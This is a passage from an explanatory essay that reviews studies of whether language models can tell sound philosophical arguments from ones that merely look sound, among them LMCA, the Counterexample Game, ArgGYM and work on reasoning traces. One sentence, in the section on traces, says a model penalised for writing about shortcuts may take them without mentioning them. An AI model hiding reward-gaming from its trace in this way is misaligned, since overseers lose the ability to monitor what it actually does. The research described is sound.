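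Evidence from inside models gives some support to both sides. Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity, and when they changed that activity to flip a piece, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. Training can therefore teach a model to track facts that the text never states, at least when they matter enough for prediction. In Othello they matter at every move, because the position determines which moves are legal. No such rule stops a philosopher from continuing after a bad reply, so whether a reply works may matter less for predicting the text. Millière and Buckner also report later work suggesting that Othello-GPT uses many local rules, some of them conflicting, instead of one consistent method for tracking the board.

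Research on logic shows a similar mixture. One transformer, trained to track the values of variables in simple programs, began with shallow tricks and later developed a general method. Language models seem to have a general mechanism for syllogisms too, but their knowledge of the world can override it when a valid argument has an unbelievable conclusion. A model like that has some ability to judge inferences, but can't be relied on to use it in a debate where most writers already favour one answer.

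### Hands and human-like philosophy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, thinks that AI could become good at most things and stay bad at philosophy. He compared philosophy to hands, which early image generators drew with six fingers or two thumbs even when they could draw impressive landscapes. Dai thought that philosophy had the same problems, such as too few good examples and too many bad ones, but lacked what made hands fixable. Anyone can photograph more hands and see when one has too many fingers, whereas good philosophy is slow to produce and it is hard to tell whether a model's philosophy is any good.

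Image generators have become much better at drawing hands, but when Dai showed four leading chatbots a picture containing eight fingers in 2025, three counted ten and the other counted twelve. Drawing a hand and checking one seem to be partly separate skills, though this evidence is only suggestive because the programs that drew well and the ones that counted badly weren't always the same. In philosophy, the worry would be a model that writes replies that look excellent but can't tell when one of them is flawed.

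The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, is more optimistic about ability. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), he describes philosophy as extending concepts such as "honest" or "knowledge" from everyday cases, where we know how to apply them, to unfamiliar ones. He thinks that sufficiently advanced AIs will probably be able to do human-like philosophy, the kind that humans would endorse on reflection, by default, and that the harder problem is getting them to actually do it.

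Carlsmith's reason is that an AI better than humans across the board is also better at philosophy. This has little to do with predicting text. It is true by the definition of "across the board", and it leaves open whether an AI could become better at nearly everything else first. Carlsmith accepts that the timing matters and that developers may have to teach philosophy specifically. He also says that philosophy, especially ethics, is unusually hard to evaluate because no experiment can settle who was right.

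Carlsmith defines good philosophy as whatever humans would endorse on reflection, which makes the first premise easier to defend. Under this definition, human writing is evidence of what good philosophy is, and a model that predicts people well has learned something relevant. But people mostly write what they think at the time, often to meet a deadline, so the written record contains much less of what they would think after reflecting for as long as they liked.

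In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, Dai doubted that current methods could make up for slow and expensive human feedback, and asked what would happen if AIs overtook humans in most areas while their philosophy lagged behind. He added that a model might look philosophically competent while missing important parts of human philosophy. He also argued that since philosophers disagree so much, a lot of existing philosophy must be wrong, which makes it awkward to train on. Another commenter thought it could be a mistake to build reflective equilibrium into what AIs learn. Carlsmith describes this method, which adjusts principles and intuitions until they fit together, as typical of philosophy, but some philosophers reject it.

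Carlsmith suggests training on excellent examples, especially examples of people extending a concept to a real case they have to deal with. He prefers these to the theoretical arguments found in most academic papers. The formula is another reason to prefer them. Someone who has to act on a conclusion may find out it was mistaken and write about that, whereas someone writing a paper can usually stop at the reply.

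### Training models on arguments

A few experiments test more directly what a model learns from predicting arguments. In an early one, *Critical Thinking for Language Models*, Betz, Voigt and Richardson (2021) trained three sizes of GPT-2 on short, computer-generated arguments that were all valid. In a typical argument, the premises are that Susan is a friend of Chloe and that no sister of Lisa is a friend of Chloe, and the conclusion is that Susan is not a sister of Lisa. The arguments followed 71 patterns. Some models were trained on only a few of these patterns and then tested on completing the conclusions of arguments that followed other patterns.

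The models supplied the right final phrase, such as "sister of Lisa", 85.4% of the time on patterns missing from their training, compared with 21.4% for ordinary GPT-2. When they also had to choose whether to put "not" before the phrase, their accuracy was 60.3%, and 16.9% of their answers were the opposite of the right conclusion. With new subjects and wording as well, accuracy fell to 45.8% and opposite conclusions rose to 22.1%. So the models had learned something general about inference, but they were much better at supplying the right phrase than at choosing whether to negate it.

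Training on these arguments also improved accuracy by 5 to 17 percentage points on a general test of whether one sentence follows from another. It didn't help with finding the missing premise in an everyday argument, or with a critical thinking test from China's civil service exams. Models without GPT-2's pretraining learned nothing from the arguments. Because all the arguments were valid, the training could reward a model for reaching the right conclusion but not for noticing a bad argument. Betz and colleagues suggested adding examples of correctly diagnosed fallacies.

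The models in the newer study by Ryu and colleagues learned to reconstruct arguments, which means listing the premises, including unstated ones, and showing how they lead to the conclusion. To make the training examples, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 reconstruct 2,850 arguments, 174 of them with deliberately inserted fallacies. The model translated each reconstruction into formal logic, a separate program checked whether the conclusion followed, and the model then judged whether the reconstruction was faithful to the original. (Arguments with formal fallacies skipped the logic check, since they are invalid anyway.)

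One of the arguments is that we should allow abortion because we allow contraception, which also prevents the development of a potential human being. The first reconstruction relied on a premise about everything that prevents such development. The objection in the judging step was that this premise would also cover celibacy, which the original argument was clearly not about, and the second reconstruction used a narrower premise about contraception and abortion. Readers of argument-shaped text usually have to do this kind of checking themselves.

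Ryu and colleagues then trained two base models on seven tasks that involve judging arguments. They compared models with no prior preparation, models first trained to predict the text of the 2,850 arguments, and models first trained to reconstruct them. The table gives the scores for the larger model, which has 8 billion parameters. Some scores are percentages of correct answers, and others are F1 scores, a related measure that also runs from 0 to 100.

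| Task | No preparation | Argument texts only | Reconstructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick the better argument (first dataset) | 35.0 | 35.3 | 37.8 |
| Pick the better argument (second dataset) | 92.5 | 92.6 | 92.9 |
| Predict whether a rebuttal changes the author's view | 53.3 | 50.6 | 56.7 |
| Decide whether a conclusion adds anything to its premises | 53.1 | 46.4 | 53.4 |
| Find the unstated premise | 91.7 | 88.6 | 92.6 |
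| Check an answer about US civil procedure | 54.7 | 57.9 | 62.9 |
| Answer logic questions from admission tests | 84.5 | 83.7 | 85.4 |

Learning to reconstruct arguments helped both the larger model and the 4-billion-parameter one on all seven tasks, though some of the gains are tiny. The middle column is the most relevant to the third premise because it shows models whose only extra practice was at predicting arguments. After that practice, the larger model got worse on four tasks, while the smaller one improved on six, though usually by less than it did with reconstructions. Practice at prediction doesn't seem to be a dependable way to teach judgement, at least with a few thousand arguments, which is very little text compared with pretraining.

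The models also learned to produce the reconstructions by next-token prediction. But while the author of an ordinary essay can leave out a doubtful premise, a reconstruction has to include it, so the words that come next depend on how the argument works. Claude had already done that analysis, however, so the smaller models were partly learning from a stronger model's judgement. The results show that models can learn some judgement from text if someone first puts enough of it there.

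## Experiments that separate the form of an argument from its soundness

One way to test whether a model can judge arguments is to show it two objections that look alike, one good and one bad. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that makes this possible, called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). It contains texts that defend a position, objections to those texts, and experts' ratings of the objections. The topics include ethics, the philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety.

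The experts rate objections because nobody can look up whether a position like utilitarianism is true, but they can often agree that an objection doesn't apply to the position. For example, a utilitarian and a critic can both see that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness is nearly irrelevant to someone who explicitly defends utilitarianism only for finite cases.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

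Many philosophers, following David Hume, think that premises about what is the case can never establish a conclusion about what ought to be. One text in LMCA offers this argument as a refutation: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The argument is valid, and according to the text both premises are purely factual, since the first is about what Aunt Dahlia believes and the second is about whether her beliefs are true.

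Two of the objections to this text have the same structure. According to both, the argument is valid but does not get from "is" to "ought", because one of its premises already contains an "ought". That premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline in the first objection, and that all her beliefs are true in the second.

The first objection fails because it is a fact about Aunt Dahlia that she has an opinion about Bertie's duties, and someone with no moral views could confirm it by asking her. In the same way, "my nephew believes in ghosts" can be true even if there are no ghosts. The second objection works because, if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do, and that is a moral claim.

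Three experts gave the first objection 0, 0 and 0.1 for strength, on a scale from 0 to 1, and all three gave the second objection 1. Claude Opus 4, a model that Anthropic released in 2025, gave the first objection 0.9. The model wrote that the premise is "grammatically descriptive" because it describes a belief, but that it "smuggles in normative content". The fact that the premise describes a belief defeats the objection, but the model treated it as a minor concession. Its explanation is wrong, even though it reads like a judgement that weighs both sides.

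Opus 4 may have been relying on familiar arguments. Critics of this kind of argument usually look for a hidden "ought" in the premises, and the model's explanation refers to it as "a well-known fallacy". Here that objection applies to one premise and not the other, so knowing the objection isn't enough.

This is a single example, and one of Opus 4's largest mistakes on the dataset, though Cooper and colleagues call it fairly typical of how models fail, by reaching a verdict without much thought. The two objections also differ somewhat in form, because the good one is longer and includes an explanation. And a model that gives the bad objection 0.9 might give the good one a higher score, which would mean it can tell them apart but has a very low standard for what counts as strong.

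### What the experts rate, and how well models agree

Experts give each objection in LMCA seven ratings. Centrality is how much the position would weaken if the claims under attack were false, and strength is how far the objection refutes those claims. Their product estimates how much of the position the objection refutes. If the product is 0.25, someone who was certain of the position should lose a quarter of that confidence. The experts also rate correctness (the share of the objection that is true), clarity, dead weight (the share that contributes nothing), whether the objection sticks to a single issue, and overall quality.

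Under these rules, an objection gets very little credit for its form. The author's confidence doesn't count, so "X is wrong" and "X may not hold" get the same strength if the reasons are the same. An objection that only reports what most philosophers think gets a strength of 0. A complaint that the position ignores "the nuanced complexities of the issue" adds nothing unless the author names those complexities. An objection can also consist entirely of true statements and still have no strength. A reply about speech and print, for example, would have none if it only observed that novelists write their books down.

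To check how subjective the ratings are, four to six experts independently rated up to 52 objections each, then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing them. Most of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less, including one between raters who held opposite views about the objection's conclusion. Three stayed large, including one about an objection to the claim that poverty doesn't reduce freedom, because only other people's active interference can. The objection is that it would be odd to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Ratings of its strength ranged from 0.30 to 0.83. The experts had different intuitions about the case, and the objection depends almost entirely on those intuitions.

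Cooper and colleagues then tested whether models ranked two objections to the same position in the same order as the main rater, Emery Cooper. The penalty for a wrong order is the gap between Cooper's two overall ratings, and the penalty for a tie is half that gap. Cooper gave the two Aunt Dahlia objections 0 and 1, so the penalty for reversing them is a full point. The average penalty was 0.173 for random ratings, 0.158 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.099 for Claude Opus 4, and 0.080 for GPT-5, the best model tested. Always choosing the wrong order would give about twice the penalty of random ratings, so GPT-5 got roughly three quarters of the comparisons right, weighting each by its gap.

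A reasoning trace made little difference. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's penalty from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty. The researchers guess that models learn to use traces mainly on mathematics and code, and don't apply this skill to philosophy. In a later and smaller test, Opus 4.8 had a somewhat lower penalty when it reasoned in writing (0.050) than when it didn't (0.065), so traces may be starting to help.

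The dataset can't show how often models write bad objections, because the researchers selected which model-written objections to include. Models wrote 478 of the 951 objections in the original version. The researchers generated a large number, had their best model judges rate them all, and picked some that the judges disagreed about and some that the judges rated highly, whether rightly or wrongly. This selection makes the test harder for models, but differences in style could make it easier. The long objections that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong, while the models' objections are disproportionately weak, so a judge could do fairly well just by recognizing whether a researcher or a model wrote each one.

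### Does style mislead the judges?

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a follow-up that uses the same dataset, looks at how the open model Qwen 3.6-27B rates very bad objections. One of its test sets contained 100 objections that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. Qwen gave 0.9 or more to 29% of those written by models, but only 10% of those written by people. One explanation is that fluent, confident prose raised Qwen's ratings. Another is that the selection process favoured objections that model judges overrate, although the researchers hadn't chosen any to fool Qwen specifically.

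The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen on a few hundred expert ratings, without explanations for the ratings. Afterwards it rated none of the 100 bad objections 0.9 or higher. It also got better at ranking objections, so it hadn't just lowered every rating by the same amount. The improvement remained when the researchers reworded the objections. On one test set, longer training on 262 objections cut the ranking penalty from 0.111 to 0.053.

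A few hundred ratings can't teach a model much philosophy, so Qwen had probably already gained some ability to tell good objections from bad ones in pretraining, and fine-tuning got it to use that ability. If so, the result is evidence for the third acquisition, an ability to judge, and a model's ratings before fine-tuning understate that ability. But part of the gain may have other explanations. Qwen may have relied on cues that survive rewording, such as how specific an objection is, and it may have learned one person's taste, since Cooper rated almost everything in the dataset.

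LMCA has since grown to 1,461 objections to 560 texts. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines it with two other tests. One checks whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent, for instance whether it ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The other has 407 multiple-choice decision theory questions, most of them original, about situations such as dealing with a near-copy of oneself. LMCA makes up 60% of the index and the other two tests 20% each.

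The index runs from 0 for random guessing to 100. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, the LMCA part is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Experts' ratings are noisy, so even an ideal judge would get only about 85 on this part. The ceiling for the whole index is therefore about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. The best models' scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the decision theory questions correctly, so models had almost reached the ceiling there, and most of the remaining gap was in judging objections and staying consistent.

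### Counterexamples and repairs

The index measures only how well models rate objections. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) had models write objections and respond to them, using a game that philosophy students play. One player defines a concept, another finds a case that the definition gets wrong, and the first player repairs the definition. One instance of a model supplied the counterexamples and another supplied the repairs, over repeated rounds. Every round therefore has the same form, and only the quality of the moves varies.

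Drucker, a philosopher, wrote simple starting definitions for 20 concepts, ten nouns and ten verbs. In one version of the game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds, producing 6,000 pairs of counterexample and repair across all games. In the other version, Claude Opus 4.5 played against itself for ten rounds at a time, producing 1,200 more.

The first definition of a game was an activity done for fun. Opus objected that a stressed professional who hates every minute of poker is still playing a game, and all five human raters accepted the counterexample. Opus then objected to the repaired definition that children's make-believe is a game without fixed rules. Four of the five raters rejected this objection because they didn't think make-believe without rules is a game. Opus, acting as a judge, accepted it and appealed to what developmental psychologists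 and game theorists say. In LMCA, an appeal to authority would have earned no credit for strength.

The raters, two authors and three graduate students in philosophy, judged 60 counterexamples from early rounds of Opus's games. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus accepted 60%. In 96 of the 108 cases where a rater and Opus disagreed, Opus accepted the counterexample and the rater did not. Opus had also written these counterexamples, so it may have favoured its own work.

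Opus was more lenient than the human raters, but it agreed with them more than chance would predict. Its Cohen's kappa with individual raters (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.23 to 0.46, compared with 0.10 to 0.38 among the raters themselves. Opus seems to have distinguished better counterexamples from worse ones fairly well, but to have set too low a standard for accepting one. Qwen's ratings before fine-tuning were similar in this respect, and they improved a good deal once the model was exposed to an expert's standard.

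Playing more rounds didn't improve the definitions much. In the mixed games, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, but its accuracy, as rated by Opus, rose slightly in the first two rounds and then levelled off. The share of counterexamples that were valid by Opus's lenient standard fell from 48% to 9% over the game. Models given the whole history of the game did no better than models given only the current definition. The definitions became more list-like as they grew, even though the instructions told the repairing model not to just list exceptions. In Opus's games, some conditions kept disappearing and coming back. For example, the requirement that an expert understand principles was added or removed about four times in ten rounds.

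Improving definitions could explain some of the decline, since better definitions have fewer counterexamples, but they can't explain most of it, because accuracy had levelled off by the third round. A likelier cause is that the game always requires another move. A model that can't find a real counterexample still has to write something that looks like one, and the other model then has to repair a definition that may have nothing wrong with it. This shows that the models have a firm grasp of the form of the exchange but are much less reliable at judging whether an objection is sound. It doesn't show that people would do better, since Drucker and Mahowald didn't have people play 50 rounds.

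Drucker and Mahowald suggest that models may easily define lying, consent and knowledge because philosophers have written so much about them. Their starting definition of lying was saying something you don't believe is true. Novelists are an obvious counterexample, and a model could recall both this counterexample and the usual repair to the definition.

### Arguments from books and arguments from a generator

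One way to measure how much a model relies on memory is to remove the text it is supposed to be reading. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) uses well-known arguments from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. Along with the relevant passage, a model received either the premises and had to supply the conclusion, or the conclusion and had to supply the premises.

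The researchers then removed the passage from the questions about conclusions. Scores barely fell, and many rose. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the right claims and adds fewer wrong ones. GPT-5.1's score rose from 0.544 to 0.679 in the version that named the ethical theory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained between 0.13 and 0.27 in every version. The Claude models' scores rose or fell only slightly. Kierans and colleagues conclude that the models have already learned these arguments and don't need the passage, which sometimes distracts them by suggesting further conclusions.

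Memory is a plausible explanation, but the models still had the premises, and a good reasoner can often work out the conclusion from those. One of the study's sample questions is about Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that guarantees a lifetime of pleasure cut off from reality. The premises are roughly that refusing the machine would be irrational if pleasure and pain were all that mattered, and that refusing it isn't irrational. Someone who had never heard of Nozick could conclude that pleasure and pain aren't all that matters. So the experiment shows that the models didn't need the passage, but it doesn't show whether they recalled the conclusion or inferred it from the premises. Changing the second premise to say that refusing the machine *is* irrational would help distinguish the two. The famous conclusion would no longer follow, but a model relying only on memory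 would probably still give it.

The scores also depend heavily on the prompt. Claude Opus 4.5's score on the questions about premises rose from 0.510 to 0.662 when the researchers told it how many premises to list. Another model graded the answers, and its grades agreed only moderately with a human's (a kappa of about 0.52). Nobody has measured how well people do on the same questions.

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of memory by generating new arguments from abstract symbols. Its problems use ASPIC+, a formal system that builds on Dung's framework by specifying each argument's premises, the rules it uses, and which of these take priority over others. A program computes which arguments survive attack, so answers can be marked right or wrong without raters. The benchmark has 1,440 problems of twelve kinds. Some ask a model to analyse a set of arguments,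 such as by saying which claims stand or explaining why one fails. Others ask it to change the set, such as by adding something that defeats a claim.

The best tested model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82.4% of the problems completely, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 45.0%. (The researchers didn't test Claude or OpenAI's proprietary GPT models.) Many of the wrong answers were nearly right. When DeepSeek had to say which claims stand, it scored 89.7 out of 100 with partial credit but got only 34.2% of the answers entirely right. Formatting mistakes explain almost none of the failed analysis answers, since only 6 of 11,671 across 20 model configurations were correct answers in the wrong layout.

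Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 92.9% of the problems when it had to compare arguments by the strength of their last uncertain step, but 71.8% when it had to compare them by the strength of their weakest part, which requires looking back through the whole argument. Each rule had its own separately generated problems, so the problems themselves could account for some of the difference. On a few tasks, other models did better under the second rule.

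Deveci and colleagues also used the program's verdicts to train a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, by reinforcement learning. Its success rate on new problems rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. Most of the gain came from tasks that involve changing a set of arguments, such as building an attack that works, where success rose from 24.4% to 80.0%. On the analysis tasks, which involve working out which claims stand, it rose only from 16.4% to 26.6%. The analysis tasks are stricter, because an analysis has to match the one right answer while any successful attack counts as correct. Even so, training models to win arguments may not be enough to make them good at judging arguments.

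The problems are new, so a model can't solve them by recalling known arguments, or from layout alone. ArgGYM therefore tests judgment, but only the part that a diagram can represent. It doesn't test whether a model can tell a real attack from an apparent one in prose, which is what Opus 4 got wrong about Aunt Dahlia. Training on the symbols carried over unevenly to ordinary language. Accuracy rose by 1 to 2 percentage points on three tests of reasoning with exceptions, stayed the same on two others, and fell by 2 points on one set of yes-or-no questions of the same general kind.

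### Reasoning traces with spoiled content or scrambled order

Researchers can also separate form from soundness in a model's training data. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,618 reasoning traces that another model had written while solving mathematics problems. They then repeated the training with damaged versions of the traces. The table shows the model's average accuracy, in percent, on four sets of mathematics problems.

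| Traces used for training | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None (the original model) | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| Two thirds of the steps deleted | 53.5 |
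| All steps deleted, leaving only the final solution | 49.5 |

The model learned nearly as much from traces with wrong answers, or from traces full of false sums, as from correct ones. Shuffling the steps removed the benefit entirely. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters much more than its content. Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. One of the four sets, from the AIME 2024 competition, has only 30 problems, so the reported 3.3-point drop there after half the digits were replaced is a single problem.

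But "structure" here means more than argumentative form. A step like "that can't be right, because the total is negative" makes sense only after the calculation it refers to. Shuffling the steps puts moves in the wrong order, but it also separates corrections from the mistakes they correct, so the experiment doesn't show which of these caused the harm. Content also matters somewhat, since replacing every digit reduced accuracy to almost nothing, presumably because the model had learned to write random numbers.

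The results make sense if the original model could already do the arithmetic and the traces supplied a form for using that ability, by teaching it when to check its work, try something else or start again. Words that signal an objection, like "wait", were neither necessary nor sufficient for better answers. A model trained on traces with two thirds of the steps deleted used such words 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as much, but it was no more accurate. Removing the sentences with those words from otherwise intact traces did little harm.

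*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) goes further by training transformers from scratch on formal problems, such as finding a path through a maze. The training data included traces from a solver, and a program can check every step of these traces. Models trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote invalid traces and still reached the right solution. Models trained on traces unrelated to the accompanying problems did about as well overall, and better on problems unlike those in their training.

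These traces contain search steps and no philosophical objections, and the models could do only one kind of task. But the experiment shows that a trace can improve a model's answers without being a sound argument for them. A model can also act differently from what it writes in its trace. For example, a model penalised in training for writing about shortcuts may learn to take them without mentioning them.

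### Do objections in a trace change the answer?

A model that objects to its own reasoning may be testing it or only producing text that looks like a test. If it is testing its reasoning, some of its objections should lead it to replace a wrong answer with a right one. *First Try Matters* (2025) checks this in eight reasoning models by comparing the first answer in each trace with the final one. Most of the reflection after the first answer confirmed it, and the final answers were only slightly more accurate than the first ones.

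The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. They spent much of the trace reaching a first answer on difficult competition problems, but on easier ones they reached an answer early and then rechecked it repeatedly. Someone checking for mistakes would reflect more on the hard problems, where mistakes are more common. The pattern fits a model that has learned, as a matter of form, that traces contain a certain amount of checking. Length limits could also play a part, if a model that has already written a lot has less room left for checking.

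A good check should confirm a correct first answer, so a model that seldom makes mistakes will seldom change its answer. Cases where the first answer is wrong are more informative, and the models rarely corrected those answers. By contrast, Kou and colleagues found that planted errors often prompted OLMo-3 to write "wait". But those errors were arithmetic slips, while a model's own wrong answer may come from a misunderstanding that it repeats when it checks.

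*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) gives a more favourable account of internal disagreement. It compares traces from reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 with those of ordinary chat models. The reasoning models' traces look more like a conversation, in which one voice asks questions, another answers, and they disagree and then settle on something. When the researchers strengthened an internal signal associated with conversational surprise, such as "Oh!", in a smaller DeepSeek model, its accuracy roughly doubled on a puzzle that involves combining numbers to reach a target. Because they changed only this signal, the result is better evidence of cause and effect than a count of how often the word "wait" appears.

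The study also reports that base models became more conversational when rewarded only for accuracy. But the small model that Kou and colleagues trained to write "Wait" stopped producing the word entirely under similar rewards, even as its accuracy nearly doubled.

The two findings about reflection may be compatible. *First Try Matters* measures what happens after the first answer, while disagreement could have most of its effect earlier, when the model is still choosing an approach. Training experiments in the paper support this, since models trained on traces with more reflection mainly got better at reaching the right answer the first time. If so, a model's early doubts about how to solve a problem are more likely to affect its answer than doubts it raises after it has reached one.

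## What an objection and its reply are evidence of when a model wrote them

A defence of a thesis, complete with an objection and a reply, is evidence for the thesis only if such a defence is likelier to appear when the thesis is defensible than when it isn't. The likelihood ratio measures how much likelier. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false, and it turns old odds into new ones:

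new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The figures in this example are invented. A philosopher tries to answer an objection to her thesis, and gives up the paper if she can't. She completes a reply with probability 0.6 if the thesis is defensible and 0.2 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a reader who was 50% confident that the thesis is defensible should be 75% confident after seeing her reply. A language model given the same job completes a reply with probability 0.98 if the thesis is defensible and 0.95 if it isn't. That ratio is about 1.03, so the model's reply should move the reader from 50% to about 51%.

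This would still hold even if the model's replies were better than the philosopher's on average, because the model would have written something either way. A model's failure to reply would be more informative. Its likelihood ratio is 0.02/0.05, which would lower the reader's confidence to 29%, but it happens in fewer than 4% of cases.

A person's reply can be just as uninformative when many people have tried to write one. If ten philosophers work on the objection independently, at least one will almost certainly complete a reply if the thesis is defensible, and will do so with probability 0.89 if it isn't. A reader who learns only that someone has published a reply should then be only 53% confident that the thesis is defensible. A model trained on a large literature is in a similar position, since it can reproduce whichever reply someone wrote.

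The reasoning so far relies only on the fact that a reply exists. A reader who can follow the reply can also use its content as evidence, which can be far more informative.

### A sign of competence, or an argument to check

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. One way is to assess the argument itself. A listener who has good reason to believe the premises, and to believe that they support the conclusion, has what Goldman calls direct argumentative justification. Laypeople can seldom assess an argument this way, because many of the premises belong to the experts' field.

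The other way is indirect. Suppose that whenever one expert offers evidence, her rival rebuts it, but she never rebuts his. A listener who can't tell whether any of the rebuttals are correct may still infer that the rival probably knows more and is therefore probably right. Goldman thinks this inference is reasonable but far from conclusive. He trusts quick, smooth answers even less, because trained debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. He also cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that demeanour is least trustworthy where people pay a lot for it. Preference training is similar, since raters reward answers that read well.

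Goldman's sign of expertise depends on an opponent who tries to answer and can't. A model's essay has no such opponent, because the model writes both the objection and the reply. A debate between two copies of a model also lacks one if both copies can always produce another rebuttal. In Drucker and Mahowald's game, the counterexamples and repairs continued for 50 rounds, long after the definitions had stopped improving.

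Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best guide to whether someone is an expert. Almost nobody can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something. Models have built up this kind of record in mathematics and code, where other people can check their answers. Philosophical claims can hardly ever be checked this way, so a reader has to guess how far a model's record in mathematics carries over to philosophy.

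A competent reader can also use some arguments without any opinion about their author. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, calls a mathematical proof transferable if a relevant expert will become convinced just by considering its steps, however anyone came up with them. He contrasts this with the Miller-Rabin test, a fast test for prime numbers. If a number n isn't prime, a quick calculation will show this for at least three quarters of the smaller numbers it is tried with. Someone who tries ten smaller numbers at random, and finds that none of them shows n to be composite, can be nearly certain that n is prime, because a composite number would pass all ten trials less than once in a million.

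The person who ran the test has excellent evidence, but a reader of the published list of ten numbers may not. For many composite numbers, a dishonest or careless author could easily pick ten smaller numbers that fail to show the number is composite, so the reader has to trust that the choice was random. According to Easwaran, this is why mathematicians reject such proofs even though they accept long deductive ones that are more likely to contain a mistake. Don Fallis, whose work Easwaran was answering, replies in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* that transferability doesn't explain why they reject probabilistic proofs completely. Their dispute is about what mathematicians ought to accept, and it doesn't affect the difference between evidence that a reader can check on the page and evidence that depends on how somebody produced the page.

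Readers can check some parts of most philosophical arguments for themselves but must take other parts on trust. The reply that lying requires speech is transferable, since any reader can think of a false label on a medicine bottle and see that the reply fails. The claim that "most critics have now abandoned this objection" isn't transferable, and neither is the suggestion that the objection on the page is the best one available. Readers often trust a philosopher on such points without noticing. A commenter on a 2026 post at the philosophy news site Daily Nous noticed this trust only after giving Claude a half-written paper to continue. Some of the reasoning in the result was hard to follow, and the commenter had no confidence that it made sense and was worth the effort, as they had always assumed with human authors.

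### Do only the merits count?

Many philosophers think the origin of an argument shouldn't matter. In *Publishing Robots* (*Inquiry*, 2025), Eva, Hadsell and Huitt argue that if AI can write an excellent philosophy paper, journals should strongly consider publishing it. They imagine Bob, who wakes in the night to find that he has written an excellent paper in his sleep. They think a journal should surely publish it, even if he had produced it by throwing his laptop down the stairs. They also think Gettier's coins example would be just as good if we discovered that he wrote his famous paper only to get tenure and didn't care whether its conclusions were true.

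Eva and colleagues consider the objection that models are unreliable, like a notorious climate sceptic whom a news programme should stop inviting even if he is occasionally right. They answer that a news audience has to take the guest's word for things, whereas a philosophy paper is supposed to contain the proof of its claims, so a reader can usually judge from the paper whether its argument is sound. If a terrible philosopher finally writes an excellent paper, his reputation is no reason to reject it.

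This is right about excellent papers, but a referee doesn't know in advance that a paper is excellent, as we do with Bob's and Bill's. She has only her own verdict, which is sometimes wrong. Suppose she accepts 90% of the sound arguments she reads and 40% of the unsound ones. If half of the arguments she reads are sound, then out of every 100 she reads, she accepts 45 sound ones and 20 unsound ones, so she should be 69% confident in an argument she has accepted. If only a tenth are sound, she accepts 9 sound ones and 36 unsound ones, so she should be 20% confident, even though her skill and her experience of reading a convincing argument are the same in both cases.

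The table gives her proper confidence in an argument she has accepted, for this reader and three others.

| Sound arguments accepted | Unsound arguments accepted | Confidence if half are sound | Confidence if a tenth are sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 5% | 95% | 67% |
| 90% | 40% | 69% | 20% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 10% |

Where an argument came from makes no difference only to the perfect reader in the top row. Mathematicians with a proof checker are very close to that row. Another commenter at Daily Nous asked in July 2026 whether a solution to the Riemann hypothesis would still be worth reading if an AI had found it. Once a proof checker has certified such a proof, people can believe the theorem without knowing how often the AI is wrong.

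The base rate of sound arguments in AI-written philosophy matters, but nobody knows it. The closest measurement is probably from Drucker and Mahowald's game, where human raters accepted about a third of Claude Opus 4.5's early counterexamples. That covers one model and one kind of objection, and the raters often disagreed. Measurements of readers' error rates also exist, but the 90% and 40% here are not among them. A single base rate for all AI-written arguments would also be too crude to be much use, because a short reply to a well-known objection and a new theory of consciousness are not equally likely to be sound.

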